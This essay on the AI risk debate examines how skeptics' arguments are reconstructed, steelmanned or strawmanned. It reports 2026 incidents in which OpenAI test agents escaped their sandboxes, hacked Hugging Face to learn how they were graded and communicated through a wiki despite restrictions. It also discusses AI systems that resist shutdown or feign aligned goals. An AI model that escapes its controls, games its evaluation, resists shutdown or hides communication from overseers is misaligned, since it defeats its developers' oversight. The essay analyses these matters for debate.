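# Applying charitable reconstruction equally to the arguments of AI risk skeptics

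## The dispute over AI risk and the people who doubt it

The dispute over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and disempower or kill humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early case for worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind the neural networks that modern AI runs on, have since come to share that worry. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for that work, thinks they are wrong.

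In 2026 the dispute reached the general public. That July, AI agents (programs that work through long tasks with little supervision) run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In early September Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He wrote that people at the two firms "earnestly believe [AI] could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Within two weeks *The Nation* had published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), whose title labels everyone who doubts the danger a "denier". "Skeptic" is a milder word for someone who rejects the argument that AI threatens humanity or thinks its conclusion very unlikely, though some of the people usually called skeptics reject that label too.

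Four terms come up constantly. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. *Alignment* is the match between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every mental task. A *large language model* is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models.

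Actual usage is sloppier than that. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. They limit existential risk to extinction because most of the debate is about extinction. That is convenient, but it leaves out people who think extinction is far-fetched and still fear that humans will end up with no say over their own future.

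### The risk argument

AI might contribute to a catastrophe by two quite different routes. Someone could use it as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen, or it could cause a disaster by accident. Alternatively, the system itself could pursue goals that nobody gave it. The *risk argument* concerns only the second route, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People build AI systems that are better than humans at planning, science and persuasion, because such systems are useful.
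2. These systems pursue goals. They choose actions in order to bring about some outcome.
3. The goals differ from the ones their makers intended, because nobody knows how to write down what people want in full, or how to make training instill a chosen goal.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and harder to reach after a shutdown, so the systems seek power and resist correction.
5. Systems that can outthink people succeed at this, and humans lose control for good.

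The usual illustration of step 3 is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Step 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same subgoals.

Defenders have stated the argument at several levels of detail. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets it out in six premises about the period up to 2070. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces it to three conditional claims: superhuman systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably achieve them. Critics recognize the same argument. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, attacks the mathematics offered for step 4 and describes his target, in terms Carlsmith could accept,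 as the claim that agents with a wide variety of goals will want power and will disempower humanity in getting it.

Swoboda and colleagues include an "intelligence explosion" in their version of the argument, in which a system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon leaves humans behind. Grace treats this as optional because AI could also take over gradually, by accumulating money and influence faster than people do. A critic who shows that an intelligence explosion will not happen therefore weakens Swoboda and colleagues' version but does not refute Grace's.

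Step 2 also assumes more than it seems to. Grace points out that "having goals" can mean at least two things. A *utility maximizer* always takes whatever action best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes, and such a system has a reason to seek control of nearly everything. But a machine could also tidy a house reliably by following a vast number of if-then reflexes, without ever looking for a new way to get houses tidied. The argument requires something close to a maximizer. Commercial demand for useful AI gives companies a reason to build systems with goals in some sense, but it is much less clear that it gives them a reason to build anything close to a maximizer.

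### Who denies what

LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of AMI Labs, disputes steps 1 and 4. He argues that large language models will not lead to human-level AI (step 1), though he expects other kinds of system to get further, and AMI Labs exists to build them. He also argues that intelligence does not by itself bring any drive to dominate (step 4). The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported remarks LeCun made at a meeting in Seoul in October. LeCun said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He said it understands the physical world poorly, and that robots will need an entirely new sort of system that predicts what to do next as a person does. He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear and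 take over, a point that bears only on the sudden version of step 5.

Emily Bender, a linguist, rejects the argument at a much earlier step. She is best known for claiming that language models handle the form of language without understanding any of it. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls the extinction story "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech". It quotes *The AI Con*, Bender's book with Alex Hanna, which rates the evidence for the doom scenarios as thin or nonexistent. The book describes "Doomers" and "Boosters" as two faces of one coin, both believing that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful, and differing mainly in mood.

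Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, accept much more. They set out their normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now, and compare it to electricity, but they deny that rapid gains in capability bring rapid loss of control. They argue that AI changes society only as people put it to use, which takes decades and gives institutions many opportunities to intervene. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they warned readers not to take them for AI skeptics and said their view could count as skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

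Another group says that the topic draws attention away from harms AI is causing now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and leading critic of the industry, has said this for years. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that company leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and so escape liability under existing law. She calls the result regulatory capture, meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to bind it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also argued that the topic is a distraction in a 2024 statement to *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote.

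Taken alone, the distraction claim does not contradict any of the five steps. A real danger can draw attention away from other real dangers, so someone could accept both the risk argument and the distraction claim. But Gebru also thinks the existential claims are overblown, and Mitchell called them "very unlikely and speculative" in the same interview, explaining that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She is therefore denying step 3, which people easily overlook when they treat her objection as only the distraction claim.

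### Where the skeptics contradict one another

Several of these positions depend on what AI can do, which has changed quickly. As of December 2026, the strongest systems work as agents, sometimes hundreds at a time, and are very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents being tested got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the test graded them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so. Bilge (2026), writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, noted that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's safety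 framework. Even LeCun, who has a low estimate of current AI, makes an exception for mathematics and software. The abilities remain uneven, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the agents in these incidents as incompetent at covering their tracks.

This record does not bear on all the skeptics equally. LeCun's case against language models is about their limits, so each new thing they can do counts against it to some degree. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that they expect slow change even if capabilities never "hit a wall", and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more doubtful of their view. A reader who finds LeCun convincing because chatbots make silly mistakes therefore has no reason yet to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. After the summer's incidents, however, the two conceded that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking and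 had trusted companies too much to take basic precautions.

They also read the same incidents differently. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked, that the "sandboxes" (the sealed environments for testing them) were leaky, and that it was all "totally preventable". Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but add that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and will stay manageable only if companies and governments invest in it. LeCun spoke in Seoul against slowing AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and propose standards for how the companies govern themselves to set the pace of development.

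The skeptics contradict each other most sharply on why company leaders talk about extinction. Gebru sees the talk as salesmanship and lobbying. LeCun calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", bad for the public and for the industry, and thinks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "completely deluded". LeCun's account implies that Amodei believes what he says, which Gebru's does not require. The two accounts still conflict if the companies meant to advertise and did it badly, because Gebru's complaint is that the strategy works. Bender and her co-authors take a position somewhere between the two. They describe a subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god, and hold that its story serves the large companies anyway.

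Bender and LeCun both scorn predictions of AI doom, but their views differ more than this suggests. LeCun wants to build machines that understand the world and plan in it, and says that AI with proper safety standards would be safer to develop than a jet aircraft. These views fit the description of a Booster in *The AI Con*.

Nobody could hold all of these views at once, so they do not form a single "skeptic's argument". Showing that language models understand what they read would answer Bender, but it would not address whether a system that understands would seek power or whether institutions would have time to react.

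### Who makes a loose argument precise

Most of these positions reach the public through interviews, which blur them. The headline on Forlini's article says LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the text, he has "zero concerns" about the rogue-agent incidents and is not worried "at all" about extinction. Such imprecision matters little in his case, but a little more for Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. In Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), the interviewer tells Jordan that he has long called the concept of superintelligence absurd. "Not absurd," Jordan answers, "but let's say it's a science-fiction term." LeCun also used the phrase "science fiction" in Seoul, about an AI takeover. Jordan was talking about a concept and LeCun about an event, but a reader could easily take them to be making the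 same claim.

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that academics have written out the case for existential risk at length, while the case against it appears mainly in opinion pieces, interviews and posts, with few scholarly attempts to develop it. Some people who have collected the skeptics' arguments did so to correct them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) distinguish flat denial from more measured doubt, which they respect. But they sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for a correct objection.

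The standard reply answers Mitchell's point about values as she put it to *El País*: a system may know what people value and still pursue something else. Grace, who was not writing about Mitchell, built a version that is much harder to dismiss. People who fear that AI will miss something essential in human values, she argues, are imagining someone writing those values down from memory and forgetting one, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Systems that learn from examples do not make that kind of mistake, and image generators trained on photographs almost never leave off a nose. A system that learned human values from enough examples might come about as close, and since people's values differ anyway, that might be good enough. Grace also names the case that would defeat this argument, a system that only pretends to share the intended goals until it is free to act on its own.

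Each part of that version can be tested and attacked separately. Grace wrote it from inside the community that worries about AI, while looking for weaknesses in that community's case. Mitchell had a few sentences in a newspaper. The contrast raises the question of who makes loosely stated arguments precise, and for which side.

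## Charity, straw men, steelmen and repair

Anyone who turns a loose argument into explicit premises has to decide what its author left unsaid. Suppose a panelist discussing AI risk makes a common remark, "If it misbehaves, we can just switch it off," and gives no further reasons. She evidently thinks there is little to worry about, but she has left out most of the steps to that conclusion. A listener could fill the gap with something foolish, with what she probably had in mind, or with something much better. Advice on how to choose usually starts from the principle of charity.

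### Charity about words and charity about arguments

The principle of charity began as a rule for working out whom a name refers to. In the late 1950s the philosopher Neil Wilson imagined a man who makes five statements about someone called Caesar: that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction and was married to Boadicea. Wilson advised picking whoever makes the most of these statements true. Julius Caesar fits the first four. The fifth is a mistake, since Boadicea was a British queen who lived a century later.

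W. V. Quine extended the idea to whole languages in *Word and Object* (1960). If a translator's dictionary makes the local people seem to constantly deny the obvious, the dictionary is probably wrong. Donald Davidson went further and held that we can begin to interpret other people's words only by assuming that they agree with us about most things.

Richard Grandy proposed a rival in 1973, the *principle of humanity*. It says that an interpreter should assume a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world, and should attribute to the speaker whatever the interpreter would believe in the same position. The two principles lead to different interpretations when a mistake is a natural one. Suppose someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 says that AI cannot do long multiplication. A listener following Wilson's rule would look for a reading on which this is true,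 while one following Grandy's principle could simply conclude that the person is wrong, as anyone would be who had seen only that chatbot. Being able to draw that conclusion is useful in a dispute where the facts change every few months.

Wilson, Quine and Davidson meant charity as a method for finding out what words mean, not as advice about debates. The method works because most of what people say is ordinary and true. In an argument about AI, both sides usually know what the words mean already. They want to know which premises the other person relies on and whether those premises support the conclusion. A rule of maximizing truth doesn't help with that, because they disagree about whether the conclusion is true, and a listener who assumed it was would have conceded the argument. Even if most of a person's beliefs have to be true before anyone can understand that person, the belief about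 human extinction could still be false.

Charity about arguments is therefore more modest. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) limits it to cases where a listener has to choose among several plausible readings, and advises giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt in those cases.

A charitable listener can assume that the speaker is using words in their ordinary sense, saying something true, arguing validly, or saying something interesting, but these assumptions can conflict. For example, "we can switch it off" in its ordinary sense means that computers need electricity and people control the supply, which is true but not very interesting. The more interesting reading is that people could shut down even a system far cleverer than themselves, which may well be false.

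In *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, a law teacher points out that charity toward a person can also make an argument easier to dismiss. A reader who finds a judge's argument strange may generously suppose that it rests on the judge's political philosophy, reject the philosophy, and never address the argument. Similarly, a reader may decide that an AI skeptic is "really" worried about the power of large companies, and then discuss only the companies.

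A charitable and faithful reconstruction of the panelist's remark might look like this:

1. AI systems run on hardware that people own and supply with electricity.
2. If a system began to do serious harm, people would notice in time.
3. People who noticed could shut it down.
4. So no AI system will permanently disempower humanity.

She never stated premise 2, but it belongs there because she takes for granted that somebody finds out about the misbehavior. *Fidelity* is how closely a reconstruction matches what the author said and would accept. A faithful reconstruction can include unstated premises like this one, but it can't leave out weak ones. Premise 3 assumes that the system does nothing to prevent the shutdown, whereas according to step 4 of the risk argument it would try to prevent it. She has given no reason for thinking otherwise, so a faithful reconstruction keeps premise 3 and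 leaves it unsupported.

### Straw, weak and hollow men

A less scrupulous listener could write this instead:

1. A machine with an off switch cannot hurt anyone.
2. AI systems have an off switch.
3. So AI systems cannot hurt anyone.

Anyone can refute this argument by pointing to a car. It is a textbook *straw man*, a weaker argument that a critic substitutes for an opponent's and then refutes.

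In 2006 the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin noticed that a critic can get the same result without misquoting anyone. In the *weak man*, the critic refutes the worst argument the other side actually made, then treats the whole position as refuted. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives the example of someone who defends local food for several separate reasons: it needs less petroleum-based fertilizer, it does not travel across the country, and it supports nearby farms. The critic shows that the fuel savings in transport are tiny and calls the movement "loco". The critic may be right about fuel but has not answered the other reasons. The same would be true if the panelist had offered three reasons for calm, with the off switch as an afterthought, and the reply had dealt only with the off switch.

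Aikin and Casey added a third type, the *hollow man*, which is an argument that nobody gave. The usual sign is a phrase like "some people say". Their example is a *Wall Street Journal* column in which Peggy Noonan attributed a grotesque attitude toward abortion to "some left-wing men" without naming any. An AI version would be "some people think we'll be fine because you can always throw a bucket of water over the server." Somebody may have said this, but until the critic identifies that person, we can't ask what they meant.

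According to Aikin and Casey, these moves are fallacious when the critic uses the distortion to end the discussion too early or to show that the opponent is not worth taking seriously. Distortion alone is not a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat has exaggerated but done nothing wrong. Nor is it fallacious to refute a popular bad argument before turning to better ones. On this account, a writer may spend a whole article on the crudest version of the off-switch argument, as long as the article does not conclude that skeptics have nothing better.

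Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that a straw man depends on an audience that does not know it is looking at a misrepresentation, and that the only way to detect one is to know what the correct representation would be. Someone who knows the skeptics' arguments only from articles that refute them therefore cannot tell whether those articles are fair.

### Repair, steelmen and iron men

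People can also misrepresent an argument by making it stronger. A *repair* adds or changes a premise so that an argument works better than its author's version. Repairing an argument as far as possible produces a *steelman*, the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can build, whether or not the opponent holds it. Skeptic Ink distinguishes steelmanning from charity, which picks a reading that the words allow, because steelmanning rewrites the argument even where the words were perfectly clear.

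A steelman of the off-switch remark has to deal with the hole in premise 3:

1. To escape human control for good, an AI system must survive every attempt to shut it down.
2. Surviving takes things that systems can get only by degrees, such as copies of themselves on other computers, money, and people willing to help.
3. Earlier and less capable systems will try this and fail, and people will notice.
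4. Companies and governments will respond by tightening their control of the hardware, and will shut systems down even when that is expensive.
5. So a permanent loss of control is unlikely.

This argument no longer assumes that the system won't resist being shut down. Its conclusion is also weaker ("unlikely"), and more of its claims can be tested against evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that the agents in the summer's incidents were incompetent at hiding what they had done lends some support to premise 3, but would have been irrelevant to the straw man. Premise 3 still fails if a system holds back until it is sure of succeeding, a possibility that also threatens Grace's argument about learned values. Premise 4 fails if a company is unwilling to turn off its most profitable product.

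The panelist said none of this, and forgetting that causes trouble. Aikin and Casey call an improved version of an opponent's argument an *iron man*, and they think it can be as fallacious as a straw man. In January 2012 the journalist Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, how his party's opposition to all tax increases fit with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever done so. The blogger Jim Hoft defended Cantor by pointing out that income tax rates were far lower after Reagan's years in office than before. That is a much better claim, but nobody had been discussing it. By crediting Cantor with it, Hoft made Stahl look as if she did not know her facts.

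Aikin and Casey think some iron men are acceptable. In one of their examples, a student objects that John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles of justice is impossible, because people who knew nothing about themselves could not know what they would want. The professor restates this as a respectable point about how social relations make us who we are. The student did not mean that, but learns from it what a good objection looks like. Aikin and Casey think the practice becomes fallacious when the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when improving it would take more time than the discussion has, when doing so would encourage the speaker to produce more bad arguments, or when it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

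That last condition matters most for the AI dispute, and it suggests a useful division of labor between two words that otherwise mean nearly the same. "Steelman" can stand for an improvement whose maker takes responsibility for it, and "iron man" for one that its maker pins on somebody else. Here is an iron man of the off-switch remark:

1. An AI system that is unsure what people want will take an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong.
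2. Such a system has a reason to let the shutdown go ahead.
3. Developers can build every powerful system this way, and will.
4. So people will always be able to switch powerful systems off.

The first two premises come from research on AI safety, and the argument is a worthwhile contribution to the discussion. It becomes an iron man when a defender adds that the panelist meant this all along and that those who answered "but it would resist" missed her point. They understood her, because she said "just" and meant that nobody needs to do anything special. The iron man requires developers to solve a hard design problem and every one of them to use the solution.

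### Two tests of fidelity

The natural way to check whether a restatement is faithful is to ask the person whose position it restates. The best-known rules for doing so come from Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist, by way of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Dennett's version, set out in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, a critic first restates the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, especially any that most people would not share, and mentions anything learned from the target. Only after that may the critic criticize the position. Dennett defends the rules partly on practical grounds, since people listen to criticism from someone who has shown that they understand. He admits that he always finds it something of a struggle to follow them.

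The first rule is a flawed test of fidelity because Dennett asks for gratitude, and people are also grateful for improvements to their arguments. Rapoport, who took the idea from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, required only stating the other person's view to that person's satisfaction. Cantor would presumably have been delighted with what Hoft did for him. The panelist might sincerely say "Thanks, I wish I'd put it that way" about the steelman, or even about the iron man. She should therefore also have to say whether she was relying on those premises before she heard them.

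The other test works without the target's good will. In 2011 the economist Paul Krugman said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied that this claim could be tested. His *The Ideological Turing Test* (2011) adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a computer passes if human judges cannot reliably tell its conversation from a person's. In Caplan's version, a person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. He suggested joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more people than Krugman.

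Caplan said the comparison should be between people of the same kind, scholars with scholars and entertainers with entertainers, and preferably within one field. He also argued that a position is more likely to be true if learning to explain it correctly nearly always leads people to accept it, and less likely to be true if people who can explain it still reject it. He conceded that this is an imperfect guide. It is particularly poor when people who find a view implausible seldom learn it, because most of those who can explain it will then be people who liked it from the start.

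*Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes an early attempt at the test, in which a libertarian contributor to the Volokh Conspiracy blog tried to simulate liberal arguments. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He blamed this partly on readers already knowing he was a libertarian, which made them suspicious, and partly on his using little aggressive rhetoric. If he was right about the rhetoric, readers were judging his style as well as his understanding.

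AI skeptics pose a further difficulty because they disagree among themselves. An impostor could side with Gebru on why company leaders talk about extinction, then with LeCun a minute later, and a mixed panel of skeptics might still judge the impostor a genuine skeptic. Only LeCun, or people who know his arguments well, can judge whether someone understands him.

### The case against steelmanning

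Some of the sharpest complaints about steelmanning come from people worried about AI risk, whose own arguments have often been steelmanned. Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, collects several in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022; "ITT" is the ideological Turing test). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that "steel-man" versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to understand each other should aim to pass the ideological Turing test. He reserves steelmanning for ideas you have met only in a garbled media account, when you suspect that someone cleverer has a better version. Steelmanning a person you are talking to suggests that you think their own version is garbled.

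Bensinger argues that "What belief does this person have?" is a question of fact, and that steelmanning tempts people to treat it as a matter of fairness, as if more respectable views deserved more points. When someone quietly replaces a mistaken claim with a better one, nobody notices the mistake and the person who made it doesn't learn from it. He likes the word "charity" even less, because people use it to mean both friendliness and accuracy. They can then dismiss any paraphrase that makes a claim sound absurd as "uncharitable", even when the claim is absurd.

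Ozy Brennan's *Against Steelmanning* (2016) gives an example about a Marxist and a liberal. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In favor of steelmanning* draws the lesson that if you put another person's argument into the form that seems strongest to you, you can lose what they are saying, including its most important insight. What seems strong to people depends on what they already believe.

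The off-switch steelman has this defect. Suppose somebody asks the panelist why she thinks a system would let itself be shut down, and she answers that a program does not want anything, so nothing in it would object. The steelman's premise is that AI systems *will* try to survive, and its conclusion is that they will fail at first. Accepting that premise means conceding the point she would have defended. A worried listener finds the steelman stronger than the original because it starts from what worried listeners already think. The *crux* of their disagreement, the claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it, is whether AI systems will have drives of their own, and the steelman leaves it out.

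The economist David Henderson objects to steelmanning as discourteous as well as inaccurate. In Econlib's *Strawmen, Steelmen, and Bad Faith* (2021), he imagines someone who says that a higher minimum wage would help the lowest-paid workers and have no downside for them. Henderson would reply that some of them would lose their jobs. He would not go on to supply a more sophisticated argument for the other side, because that would treat the person's stated reason as if it were not the real one and imply that they wanted the conclusion whatever the argument. It would also give them a rationalization before they had thought about his reply. He remembers a talk at which a listener raised a weak objection and was nodding along to the answer until a friend of Henderson's interrupted to say that there were better objections. The listener then lost interest. The interruption was recognizably condescending,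 but Henderson is recalling a single incident from about twenty years earlier and says that he cannot prove it did any harm.

A commenter under the same post made the more fundamental objection that if you know the best argument against your view and still hold your view, you have already decided that the argument fails. Replacing an opponent's argument with that one then cannot teach you anything, whereas listening to the opponent might. This objection holds for steelmen that people already know, but less so for those they have to construct, as Grace did with hers about learned values.

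### What a person thinks and whether it is true

Most of these objections assume that the purpose of restating an argument is to understand its author, but sometimes the purpose is to find out what is true. A commenter under Bensinger's post gives the example of a philosophy paper that attacks another philosophy paper. Readers mainly want to know which conclusions are correct, so if the original argument is bad but a similar one is good, a critic who ignores the better argument leaves them worse informed. Another comment, under *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning*, distinguishes the two aims by imagining that everyone on the other side disappeared tomorrow. Modeling their beliefs would then be a waste of time, but their arguments might still contain something true that you had missed.

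Zack M. Davis defends repair on these grounds in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He could not pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and does not think this matters much, since he is trying to learn about the world and has strong reasons to doubt that it exists. He also does not want critics to have to pass as him before telling him he is wrong, because he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. He compares repair to programming, where a colleague suggests a change to your code, you accept it with your own corrections, and neither of you feels insulted. Davis concedes that people who believe they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and he recommends the ideological Turing test for them.

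The post *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), by a writer who signs as jp, illustrates both aims with an everyday example. A friend recommends getting a dog to someone who does not much like dogs. The friend talks about how joyful dogs are, and also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty. The listener finds the second point stronger and concludes that it would be a good idea to get a cat. That conclusion would be a very poor report of the friend's advice, but the listener has learned something from the advice. The post recommends telling people when you are offering your own spin, which it likens to fan fiction of their idea.

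The two aims sometimes help each other. Another participant in the discussion of Bensinger's post once argued with a religious acquaintance for over an hour about whether free will is compatible with a predictable world. The acquaintance finally said that they had agreed all along, in a sense, since God knows the future and people still choose freely, and that the objection had been to the participant's wording. Trying a sympathetic translation early on would have saved most of the hour. The panelist might likewise accept the steelman or explain exactly which premise she rejects, and either answer would be more informative than her original remark. Yudkowsky allows this use too, if the helper offers the steelman as a guess that also shows the helper's own assumptions, and is ready to hear that it is wrong.

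A commenter in the same discussion applies this to AI, arguing that people tend to read further into a subject when the first arguments they meet seem right to them. Those who know the arguments about AI risk best will therefore include a disproportionate number who found them convincing at the start. Intelligent people who dismissed the subject early may have sound instincts that they express in terms the experts consider naive. The commenter suggests steelmanning such people to find whatever they have seen, or paying reasonable skeptics to study the arguments in depth. Paying skeptics would represent their views more faithfully, since they would choose their own premises. The commenter's explanation might well fit the panelist, but it does not fit a critic like Thorstad, who has worked through the mathematics and whom readers need only read accurately.

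## What it means to be equally charitable to both sides

Suppose a second panelist replies to the one who trusts the off switch, "Anything that much smarter than us will end up in charge." Like her, he gives no reasons. A listener who has already built her remark into a careful argument now has to decide what to do with his. Treating the two remarks alike could mean putting the same work into both, applying the same rules to both, or making the two resulting arguments equally strong.

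### Equal effort, equal rules and equal results

Equal effort is easy for anyone to check by comparing hours or pages. It also answers a real complaint, because an argument that nobody has worked on looks worse than it is, as Mitchell's did next to Grace's fuller version of a similar thought. But some arguments need far more work than others. Thorstad has already written out his premises, so someone who spent a week repairing his paper would mostly be replacing it. A critic can also spend a week on an opponent's argument and do nothing but look for flaws.

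Being equally charitable to both sides means using the same test of whether a reconstruction is faithful to the speaker, and allowing the same amount of repair. If the listener lets the first panelist have an unstated premise about how governments would react to a dangerous system, the second panelist can have one too. But a rule can apply to everyone and still favor one side. "Add only premises that AI safety researchers find plausible" would help people who believe the risk argument, while "add only premises that the history of technology supports" would help Narayanan and Kapoor. A fair rule has to be about things like how many premises the listener adds, how far they go beyond what the speaker said, and whether they assume the point in dispute.

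Equal charity can't aim for equal results, where both arguments end up equally strong, because the two conclusions contradict each other. A permanent loss of control can't be both likely and unlikely, and rewriting the arguments doesn't change which it is. People who can't follow the details might still want equal results, since a referee who always finds for one side looks partial. But a listener determined to get a draw would have to keep repairing the weaker argument after leaving the stronger one alone, which breaks the equal rules. This method would produce a draw even between astronomy and astrology. The draw would also depend on how the listener counts sides. If LeCun, Bender, and Narayanan and Kapoor together count as one side, the risk argument gets half the credit. If they count as three, it gets a quarter, though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

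The sensible meaning of *symmetric charity* is therefore applying the same rules to both sides. Effort still matters as a means, because applying the rules to an argument requires the work of writing it out.

### The case against uneven repair

The argument for symmetric charity is short:

1. Repairing an argument makes it look stronger.
2. People mostly repair arguments whose conclusions they already favor.
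3. People judge a dispute partly by how strong the arguments on each side look.
4. So uneven repair pushes people's judgment toward what the repairers already believed.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it does not cover every kind of rewriting. Writing out the first panelist's reasoning faithfully made it look worse, because everyone could then see and doubt her assumption that people would notice the trouble in time.

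Psychologists have been studying something close to Premise 2 since the 1970s. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes an early experiment by Michael Mahoney. Mahoney gave experts in behavior modification a manuscript about how rewards affect people's own motivation, a topic on which the findings could threaten the experts' approach. The manuscript had five versions, which differed only in the results and discussion. The experts rated the same method more highly, and were readier to publish the paper, when the results suited them. The manuscript also accidentally contained a technically important typing error, and experts who got unwelcome results were significantly more likely to spot it.

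Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 who strongly supported the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates across states, and the other compared them before and after states adopted the penalty. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so the method could not explain how the students rated the studies.

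Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint those ratings in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Students gave them on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters thought the pro-deterrence study was 3.1 points better conducted than the other one and 3.2 points more convincing. Opponents rated it 1.8 points worse conducted and 2.2 points less convincing. One supporter praised the careful selection of states when the comparison favored deterrence. Another read about the same design with the opposite result and complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". Lord and his co-authors called this *biased assimilation*. Guess and Coppock found it again in 2014, when they repeated the experiment online with 118 people and adapted versions of the original materials. The gaps in perceived quality were 3.2 points for supporters and 2.8 for opponents, again in opposite directions.

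Studies of other disputes have found that both believers and skeptics favor evidence that supports their view, which gives neither side of the AI dispute good reason to think that only the other does this. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports an experiment with about 660 people on whether violent video games do harm. Believers gave a study that found an effect a rating 1.5 points higher than one that found none, while skeptics rated the no-effect study 0.8 points higher. MacCoun cites an experiment on extrasensory perception research in which the bias was stronger among hard-nosed skeptics than among parapsychologists. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found similar levels of bias in liberals and conservatives.

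These experiments test how people grade research, which is different from repairing an argument. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) is more relevant because it tests how people judge arguments. Edwards and Smith gave 54 students 14 short arguments, one for and one against a position on each of seven issues. A typical one argued that we should abolish the death penalty because it creates a chance of sentencing innocent people to death. Students were told to ignore whether they agreed and judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise. On five of the seven issues, they rated arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as those they agreed with, and took longer to read them. The two exceptions were issues on which students had found the arguments weak in general.

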